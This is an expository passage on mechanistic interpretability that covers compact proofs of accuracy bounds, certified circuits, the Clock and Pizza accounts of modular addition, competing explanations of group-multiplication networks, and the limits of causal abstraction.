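Patching and causal scrubbing test a formula on samples, so they can miss rare failures, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set. What the proof establishes about mechanism depends on what the theorem states. Work on closed-form models contains four kinds of theorem that are easy to confuse.

### Four kinds of theorem

A theorem can establish that certain weights solve a task, as in the proof that Gromov's cosine weights add correctly in a wide enough ReLU network. This proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show that any trained network uses it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* makes this objection to Gromov's paper, noting that a trained network whose weights have one dominant frequency per unit fits the formula but could still use a different algorithm.

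A theorem can also state that training leads to such weights. He et al. proved this for networks that learn groups, and Nichani et al. proved that gradient descent creates induction heads in a simplified two-layer transformer. These results do concern mechanism, since they predict the weights before anyone has looked at the network. But they rely on simplifying assumptions that usually don't hold for the network of interest.

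Other theorems are about one particular trained network. For example, a theorem might guarantee that the network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs. This guarantee is only about outputs, so a lookup table could satisfy it too.

Finally, a theorem can state that a network stays within a certain distance of a formula on every input in a set, including inputs the network gets wrong. If every logit is within 0.5 of the formula's and the formula's best answer leads by more than 1, the network and the formula must give the same answer. Such a theorem is still only a strong version of the output claim. The top-up and midpoint formulas have identical outputs on every input, so any bound that holds for one also holds for the other.

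### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-developed method for proving an accuracy bound from an explanation. Each proof combines a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b with a written argument that, for any weights, b is at most the network's true accuracy. Researchers write the argument once but have to run the calculation for each network, so they measure the proof's length by how much computation the calculation takes.

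Running the network on every input is a valid way to calculate its exact accuracy, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, the bound b = 0 is always true and requires no computation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the podcast host Filan that there are proofs between these extremes: checking half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50%, and the limit for other fractions is proportional. An explanation improves on this method if it gives a better bound with the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations produced by other methods. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a proof that takes less computation indicates a simpler one.

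### The largest of four numbers

The test case is a transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to into the logits. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by e^1.24 ≈ 3.4. For the input 10, 38, 40, 25, the number 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as 38. This is 92% of the total, and 38 gets nearly all the rest.

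Several measurements support this account. The scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so a single pattern describes almost the whole table. In a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into patterns and measures the strength of each, the first pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the second about 13. Deleting the effect of position on the scores changes the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and the largest number is that small in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

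### One proof, step by step

The longest of the proofs that use this knowledge goes as follows.

1. Multiply the network's weights out into five tables. They hold the attention scores between numbers, the effect of position on those scores, what the head copies for each number, what it copies for each position, and what the last number adds to the logits directly.
2. List the cases. A case consists of the largest number, the last number, one other smaller number and how many copies of it the input contains. There are about 180,000 of these.
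3. For each case, assume the least favourable order of the numbers and calculate the most by which any wrong logit could exceed the right one.
4. If the result is negative for every wrong answer, the network is certain to be right in that case.
5. Count an input as correct only if every case that corresponds to it has passed, and divide the count by 64⁴.

The proof covers the input 10, 38, 40, 25 through cases that contain only 10s or only 38s beside the 40 and the 25. The input is not a case itself because it has two different smaller numbers besides the last one. The head outputs a weighted average, which cannot be worse than the worst value in it. But replacing a number also changes the attention weights, and a less harmful number may receive more attention. Most of the pen-and-paper argument deals with this complication.

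For the 151 networks, this calculation proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) arithmetic operations, while running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion). The difference grows quickly with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3, while the proof by cases takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

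The argument on paper has one gap, because it assumes exact real numbers while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close it but leave this to later work.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

To shorten the proof further, a researcher has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention grows with a number's size, the calculation can put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them.

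Rough figures from one of the networks show how much this weakens the bound. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right logit typically leads by at least 7. When it attends only to a smaller number, it can favour a wrong answer by around 43 at worst. If each of the other three numbers is one below the largest, together they get 47% of the attention, and the worst-case error of 0.47 × 43 ≈ 20 outweighs the lead of 0.53 × 7 ≈ 4. If each is three below, together they get only 7%, and the error of 0.07 × 43 ≈ 3 is smaller than the lead of 0.93 × 7 ≈ 6.5. The proof therefore has to count many inputs whose numbers are close together as wrong, even though the network nearly always gets them right.

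Bounding the parts of a sum separately also weakens the bound. Suppose one contribution is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and another is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. Moving the part of the second contribution that depends only on y into the first before taking minimums brings the bound back to 10. Without this step, the average bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

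These are some of the results, with v = 64 possible numbers, k = 4 positions and residual-stream lists of length d = 32:

| Proof | Growth of the cost | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cases with three numbers | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Cases with two numbers | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
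| Same, with simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Same, with the scores' error bounded more cheaply | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the team's measure of understanding, which is the number of values a proof needs that the explanation does not supply. A proof that runs every input needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values.

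The methods in the last three rows take about the same amount of compute on a network this small. The simplified versions save much compute only with a larger vocabulary or longer lists, so a researcher who uses them on these networks loses more than half of the proved accuracy for almost no reduction in compute.

### How length, tightness and understanding are related

The paper's 102 strategies are running every input, the proof by three-number cases, and 100 shorter variants. Across all of them, shorter proofs gave looser bounds and left fewer dimensions unexplained. The second result fits the idea that writing a short proof about a network requires understanding it.

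Gross and colleagues also asked whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, an approximation that is more accurate in some networks than in others. The bounds were higher in networks where this pattern was stronger relative to the second strongest. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, and a network with a ratio one standard deviation above average had a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. For longer lists or a larger vocabulary, the ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation.

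When the team pooled all the strategies, the relationship reversed, and more understanding went with worse bounds. This happens because the strategies that use the most understanding also compress the network the most, which loses detail. The evidence for a link between faithfulness and tightness is therefore modest, and it comes from one task, one architecture and one team's proofs.

### Structureless noise

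The steep drop in the last row of the table comes from the difficulty of bounding one part of the attention scores. The scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. After removing the strongest patterns, what remains of each matrix looks like random noise, and the product of the four remainders hardly affects the scores. But this is hard to prove without multiplying the remainders out, and a short proof is meant to avoid that large computation.

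The next table compares ways of bounding the largest error in one network. Moving from one number to the next changes the unscaled score by about 7, so the last column shows each bound divided by 7.

| Method | Bound on the error | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best cheap bound found | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
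| Largest singular values of the four tables, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row-by-row bound applied to one table after another | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four tables, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

With an error bound of 14 steps, the proof cannot rule out that a number 14 below the largest gets as much attention as the largest. A bound of 390 steps is useless, since the numbers only go up to 63. In this network, using the row-by-row bound instead of the best low-compute bound lowered the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

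Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise. Random errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case bound has to allow for all of them having the same sign. If a thousand errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, while the worst case is 10. The bound for the next layer starts from this overestimate and increases it further. If each layer made the bound five times too large, the bound after three layers would be 125 times too large.

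This problem gets worse in larger networks, which have more layers and longer sums. Multiplying the tables out is computationally feasible even in a large network, as Gross agreed when Filan asked, but only if there is no nonlinearity between them. With a ReLU in between, one has to consider all the ways units might switch on and off, which is close to running the network on every input again. The paper speculates that in many cases there is no short description of why the noise cancels.

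Gross mentioned two possible remedies. Researchers could retrain a network to suppress noise that serves no function. For noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere, they would have to rearrange the network so that its parts avoid interfering by design instead of by luck. A third option is to estimate the typical error instead of the worst-case error, but this gives up the guarantee.

### Neurons as sample points of an integral

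Later work applied compact proofs to networks that carry out group operations and to the MLP, which the maximum transformer lacks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. They fixed its attention at ½ for every token, so both numbers reach each of the 512 ReLU units through the same weights. With ω = 2πk/p, a unit of frequency k and phase φ receives something proportional to

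cos(ωn + φ) + cos(ωm + φ) = 2cos(ω(n − m)/2) · cos(ω(n + m)/2 + φ).

The factor with n − m is the same for every unit of that frequency, so only the other factor varies from unit to unit. The output phase is almost exactly 2φ, as the phase rule requires. Leaving out the common factor, each unit adds ReLU(cos(ω(n + m)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωq + 2φ) to the logit for q. With infinitely many units spread evenly over all phases, the sum would become an integral:

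∫ ReLU(cos(ω(n + m)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωq + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(ω(n + m − q)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest at the correct answer. If the common factor is negative, the cosine inside the ReLU changes sign, but the integral stays the same.

A real network has only about 120 units per frequency, so its sum approximates the integral as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each unit corresponds to one rectangle. The unit's phase φᵢ determines where the rectangle samples the curve, and the size of the unit's weights determines the rectangle's width. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the error of a rectangle is at most 2∫|x − φᵢ| dx over its width. Adding up these errors, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φᵢ, gives a bound that holds for every n, m and q. The computation needed for this bound grows in proportion to the number of units,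 whereas checking every input would require running the MLP 59² = 3,481 times.

The results, as fractions of the integral's average size, are:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These bounds are informative, since a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming that the integral is zero, but they are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Much of the excess comes from the irregular spacing of the phases. The same formula would give a bound of about 0.1 for about 120 evenly spaced units that followed the phase rule exactly. In the trained network, rectangles that are too big often lie near others that are too small, and their errors partly cancel. Nobody has found a way to prove this with little computation, and Gross told Filan that the loose bound reflects a real gap in understanding.

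The theorem also covers only part of the network. It bounds the ½|x| part of ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x| at each unit's main frequency, and leaves out the biases, the weaker frequencies and everything that bypasses the MLP. The integral predicts that the logits shrink with the common factor |cos(ω(n − m)/2)|, a pattern typical of the "Pizza" algorithm. This prediction fits the ½|x| part very well (R² = 0.99), but the complete logits are fitted better by cos(ω(n + m − q)) without the factor (0.98, against 0.86 with it). This is because most units also carry a weak wave at twice their main frequency, which the theorem omits and which raises the correct logit where the common factor is close to zero.

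Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched in every unit. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies between them, and the actual error was below 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

### Certified agreement over regions of input

Both of these proofs took months of human analysis, whereas automatic verifiers can prove some properties of a network without an explanation of how it works. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a verifier to compare image classifiers with their own circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the network's units or filters, with everything outside it held at fixed values such as zero.

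The theorem states that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input z in a region Z:

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z.

Z consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images and contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody could check it by running them all. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. To find a circuit, their program starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. They compared this with the usual method, which makes the same decisions by testing sampled inputs:

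| Images | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the certified circuits agreed with the network throughout the region, by construction. Most of the sampled circuits did not, although they needed only slightly more components to do so. This is strong evidence that agreement on sampled inputs is a poor predictor of agreement on nearby ones.

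A second guarantee addresses a familiar weakness of ablation, that the result can depend on the values chosen for the removed parts. It requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for any activations of those parts that inputs in the region can produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that passed with the removed parts set to zero or average values also met this stricter condition.

The circuits keep their trained weights, so they are not closed-form models. But the same construction should work for a formula if someone can write it as a network the verifier accepts. Scale is the obstacle, because current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. The networks in these experiments are small, and the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images.

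### What a short proof reveals about mechanism

An accuracy bound describes behaviour, so any evidence about mechanism has to come from the proof. The case for treating the proof's length as evidence is that a short calculation cannot go through the inputs one by one, so it has to rely on regularities in the weights. The argument on paper holds for all weights, so a network without those regularities would get a low bound. A high bound from a short calculation therefore shows that the regularities exist and are enough to produce the right answers.

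This inference is valid, but information that is enough to produce a network's answers may not distinguish its mechanism from another. The ReLU networks for the top-up and midpoint formulas each divide their inputs into four regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of a and b. The same calculation can derive these functions for both networks and compare them with the larger of a and b. Where a is larger, it finds b + (a − b) = a for the top-up network and ½(a + b) + ½(a − b) = a for the midpoint network. Both networks get a perfect bound with about the same amount of computation, so the length of the proof doesn't show that their intermediate quantities differ.

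Certified agreement has the same limitation. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines six components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One component is x₂ itself. Two others are x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which also give x₂ when combined. Both circuits agree perfectly with the full network, so a certificate cannot show which of them, if either, should count as the mechanism.

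The experiments on the maximum transformer support the same conclusion. Gross told Filan that moving from running every input to the proof by three-number cases requires only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. One doesn't need to know that this number is the largest. So it is possible to prove a 95% bound while knowing very little about how the network works. The proofs that use the most knowledge guarantee only about 30%, but noise explains much of the loss, so the low figure is poor evidence against the explanation.

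The intermediate steps of a proof are more informative than its length. A proof that simplifies the attention scores must establish how far those scores are from a single pattern, and the bound on the modular-addition MLP depends on how closely the phases are spaced. These are proved facts about a particular network's weights, so they support the intermediate and weight claims much more directly than the final percentage does.

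### Objections and replies

Sampling is a far more effective way to measure a network's accuracy than proving a bound. Ten thousand random inputs would measure the maximum transformer's accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, while the 95.31% bound is 4.6 points too low. Gross told Filan that he wanted proofs anyway because a sample can miss rare failures, and because AI systems may soon produce explanations of networks automatically and a score based on valid proofs is hard to cheat. Filan objected that an average accuracy is of little use to someone who worries about rare disasters. Gross replied that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so a researcher can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, though the bounds might become much worse.

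Causal scrubbing also grades explanations, but it gives a perfect score to the whole network used as its own explanation. Gross argues that penalising long explanations does not solve this, because for a network that always finds the largest number, the shortest explanation is "it computes the maximum", which leaves out how the network does so. The calculation in a compact proof starts from the weights, so the proof has to account for how these particular weights lead to the answer. Gross still thinks well of causal scrubbing and expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look a lot like it.

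Much of the work in a compact proof goes into bounding small errors, which seems to have little to do with understanding. Gross distinguishes the question of how the idealised weights solve the task from the question of why the actual network behaves approximately like the idealised one. The tedious work of bounding errors belongs to the second question, and it carries over between tasks. The techniques developed for the maximum transformer worked unchanged for modular addition and group operations. This is a fair defence of the effort, though Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

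Gross said that current interpretability is "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs. Gross attributes this partly to most researchers trying to discover how a network manages to do something at all, whereas a proof also has to rule out everything that could go wrong. Gross thought the field was doing decently at discovering how networks do things.

It is still unclear whether the method can scale. In the March 2025 interview, Gross knew of no fundamental obstacle and described a new project on language models. It used crosscoders, which are wide auxiliary networks that reconstruct the activations of all layers from a small number of active features. The plan was to treat the crosscoder as a perfect description and then bound its errors, checking pairs of features for interactions instead of every text. The project was four weeks old, and Gross thought the bounds would almost certainly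 be vacuous, but hoped the size of the interactions would at least show where the explanation was incomplete.

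## Choosing between rival formulas for the same behaviour

Two formulas for the same behaviour may both be right, because networks that give the same answers sometimes work differently inside and each formula describes its own network. The standard example is modular addition, where the networks seem to differ. In other cases, researchers have explained one kind of network in two ways, and one explanation may be wrong, or both may be parts of a fuller one. The standard example of these competing explanations is the multiplication of permutations.

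### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo p = 59, some with ordinary attention and others with all attention weights held constant. Typical networks of both kinds place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is the frequency. According to the paper, the networks then use this circle in two different ways.

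A Clock network adds the angles of the two points, as Nanda and colleagues had described. This requires multiplying their coordinates, which attention can do. The logit for the answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

A Pizza network instead averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. Finding the line takes only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The logit is

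|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Here is its effect on a clock face (p = 12, k = 1), for four pairs that add up to 8:

| Pair | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 | Clock's lead over 7 and 9 | Pizza's lead over 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
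| 1, 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a Pizza network with only this frequency cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. The Pizza formula then ranks the right answer first for every pair, but for nearly opposite numbers the lead is so small that a slight error can reverse it. Other frequencies help because the pairs with a small lead are different at each frequency. One of the Pizza networks relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 2, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 44, but 0.24 at 17 and 0.95 at 3.

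The team tested this by deleting everything from the embeddings except one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. When three circles were kept, its accuracy was 91.4%. In the Clock network, accuracy did not depend on a − b, and three circles were enough for 100%.

### Measures that separate the two

The most direct test is to compare each formula with the logits. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula does this well because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), and someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with 75%.

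Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures that sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. A Pizza network adds the two embeddings first, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. For exact Clock logits, the similarity between the two responses at each pair is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. Their typical Pizza network scored 0.99 and their typical Clock network 0.33.

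Distance irrelevance uses only the logits for correct answers. It divides their average standard deviation among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b by their standard deviation over all pairs. An exact Pizza network scores 0, and the trained one scored 0.17. The trained Clock network scored 0.85, which is harder to interpret because all correct logits are equal in an exact Clock network, making the measure 0/0. A high score therefore reflects the trained network's imperfections.

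To see when each method appears, the team mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention tended to be Pizzas and those with a lot tended to be Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. Some networks may combine the two methods, using different ones for different circles.

Many networks fit neither formula. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves these arrangements for later study.

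### One algorithm after all?

Two papers with overlapping authors have since challenged the distinction. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, if you know the remainders when a whole number below 91 (7 × 13) is divided by 7 and by 13, you can identify the number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

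A prime like 59 has no such factors, so the networks use sets of numbers that are similar instead of equivalent. For a wave of frequency 17, adding 7 to a number shifts the wave by just 1/59 of a turn, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. A unit with this frequency therefore responds similarly to 0, 7 and 14. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the answer is the number that fits all the groups.

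McCracken and colleagues prove that the required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of p. Their theorem guarantees that with p = 59, 14 randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of making the right logit lead all others by more than half its own size. With p = 590, 20 frequencies are enough. They accept that the details below this level can differ, much as two programs can use the same search method but store their data differently.

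Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. Their starting point is that first-layer units in all these networks receive approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), with a phase for each input. If the phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

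Every unit of that frequency then receives a mix of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the two points' sum. The Pizza algorithm uses these numbers, whereas the Clock uses cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). If the phases are independent, the units receive mixes of four numbers, the coordinates of both points, which also differ from the Clock's pair.

To check this, they downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to the units of one frequency, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The Clock network's units were also most active when a and b were close together, a pattern that had seemed unique to Pizza networks.

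This is good evidence that attention in the Clock network has not already added the angles before the MLP receives them. But the two networks are not the same throughout, since their correct logits depend on a − b to very different degrees. Networks can add points in the same way and still differ in their logits. Yip and colleagues' network with constant attention adds points as a Pizza does, but a second wave raises the correct logits for the weak pairs, so its complete logits look more like a Clock's.

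The older terms are still in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes Clock and Pizza as two solutions to the same task and cites the 2025 unification. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still says that the standard transformer uses the Clock algorithm.

### Permutations, matrices and cosets

In the dispute over group multiplication, the researchers trained the same kind of network and disagreed about how it works. The smallest group that shows the issue is S₃, the six permutations, or rearrangements, of three objects: leaving them alone, swapping two of them (three ways), or moving all three round in a cycle (two ways). Multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. The networks in the dispute learned larger groups, mainly S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. For S₅, it must pick the product xy from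 120 possible answers for each of the 14,400 pairs (x, y). *Grokking as a Subspace Search* still used this set-up in November 2026.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda offered the earliest explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). If the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation g in S₃ rotates or reflects the triangle, so it can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(g). In this account, the network turns x and y into such matrices, multiplies them with its ReLUs, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is 2 if z is the right answer, 0 if xyz⁻¹ is a swap and −1 if it is a cycle. The modular-addition formula with trigonometric identities is a special case.

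In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman repeated the experiments on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Cosets divide a group into sets of equal size. In S₃, for example, two permutations leave object 3 in place, two move it to position 1 and two move it to position 2. Stander and colleagues found that a unit's input weights are nearly constant within such sets. In S₅, a typical unit is associated with the 24 permutations that move one particular object to one particular position. If the product xy is among these, the unit's two input weights cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise it can become active and favour the other 96 answers. With enough units, the network can rule out every answer except the right one.

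### How the two accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described the individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. The matrix account does not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account requires a unit's inputs to cancel for certain products but does not otherwise determine the weights, so many weights that meet the requirement would still give wrong answers.

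Their own explanation is easiest to follow on the triangle. Take the three corners as vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃, and choose a direction a. The network has a unit for every ordered pair of corners (b, b′), nine in all, with these weights:

- for x: b·ρ(x)a
- for y: −a·ρ(y)b′
- from the unit to the answer z: −b·ρ(z)b′

The weight for x depends only on which corner the inverse of x moves b to. Two permutations lead to each of the three corners, so the weight is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of entries from a single matrix ρ(x), as in the matrix account. Wu and colleagues prove that any set of input weights with both properties must have this form, so for one unit's weights on one input, the new description is equivalent to the two old ones combined.

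The new part is how the units add up. Multiplying by ρ only permutes the corners, so the sum over all nine units can be rearranged into

−Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(a·(b − b′)).

This depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z = xy. If b₁ points to the right and a points straight up, the logits are as follows, with the trace formula rescaled to agree at the right answer:

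| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Trace formula | Wu and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| No change (right answer) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Three swaps | 0, 0, 0 | 0.43, 0.43, −0.87 |
| Two cycles | −0.87, −0.87 | −0.87, −0.87 |

Both formulas always give the right answer, but they differ on the swaps. Averaging the new formula over all directions of a gives the trace formula, so the matrix account is right on average but misses a pattern that arises because the network uses a single direction.

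The new account also explains why, in the earlier results, the networks learn one 4 × 4 matrix representation of S₅ much more often than another. The smallest set of vectors that the more common representation's matrices permute has 5 members, so the network needs 5² = 25 units. The smallest such set for the other representation has 10 members, so the network needs 10² = 100 units.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

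Wu and colleagues then converted their explanation into a compact proof. The calculation uses the trained weights to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. In the S₃ example, this network gives the same six logits for all 36 pairs, in different orders, so running it once is enough to find the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest. The calculation then bounds the difference between the idealised and trained networks' logits for each pair. Where the margin is larger than this bound, the trained network must be right.

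For a group with |G| elements, the amount of computation grows with |G|² instead of the |G|³ needed to run every input. On S₅, this reduced the average time from 2.20 to 0.75 seconds. The reduction is modest because the group is small.

The team trained 100 networks on S₅. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average bound was only 50.4%, because most bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. The team found that many of the networks with poor bounds departed from the formula. Some used different directions a in different units, and others lacked units for some of the pairs. The 55 networks without these departures had an average bound of 91.7%.

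Neither of the earlier explanations led to a useful bound. The team's proof from the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. In one example, the idealised network favoured the right answers, but it could differ from the trained network by more than its margin in favour of those answers.

This result is strong evidence for the new account in the networks with high bounds, since a false description of their weights would be very unlikely to produce such bounds. It is weaker evidence against the older accounts. Wu and colleagues warn that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that their treatment of cosets may have been too pessimistic. The older descriptions also apply more widely, because every network the team examined had both the matrix and the coset property, while the full formula fits only about half.

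Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results were weak evidence for it.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues tried to count how many explanations pass the same tests, using networks small enough for a program to go through the possibilities. In their XOR network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input when run without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

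A search of the network for places that could hold one of two candidate algorithms gave 159 perfect matches, even after excluding those that a broader match already covered.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

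These counts are a serious warning about the tests, but they probably overstate the problem for closed-form models. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from the noise the team added, and a logic gate only has to separate high activations from low ones. A formula that has to predict a specific activation for each of thousands of inputs is much less likely to fit by accident. The problem is not confined to XOR, though, because the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

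### Translations that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how little causal abstraction means without limits on the translation between network and algorithm. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
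- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that a layer whose activations differ for every input still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough translation can recover the input from the activations and look up what the algorithm would do with it. The translation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

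Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The task is to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the patched models matched the algorithm's predictions in essentially 100% of cases, even when their weights were random. With a linear translation, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

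One obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. This removes the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and several studies have found exceptions. Even linear translations sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

The other reply is to test the translation on new material. The flexible translation failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. The theorem establishes only that a suitable translation exists, not that one learned from examples will generalise. New sentences alone are not a strict enough test, because the translations had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names.

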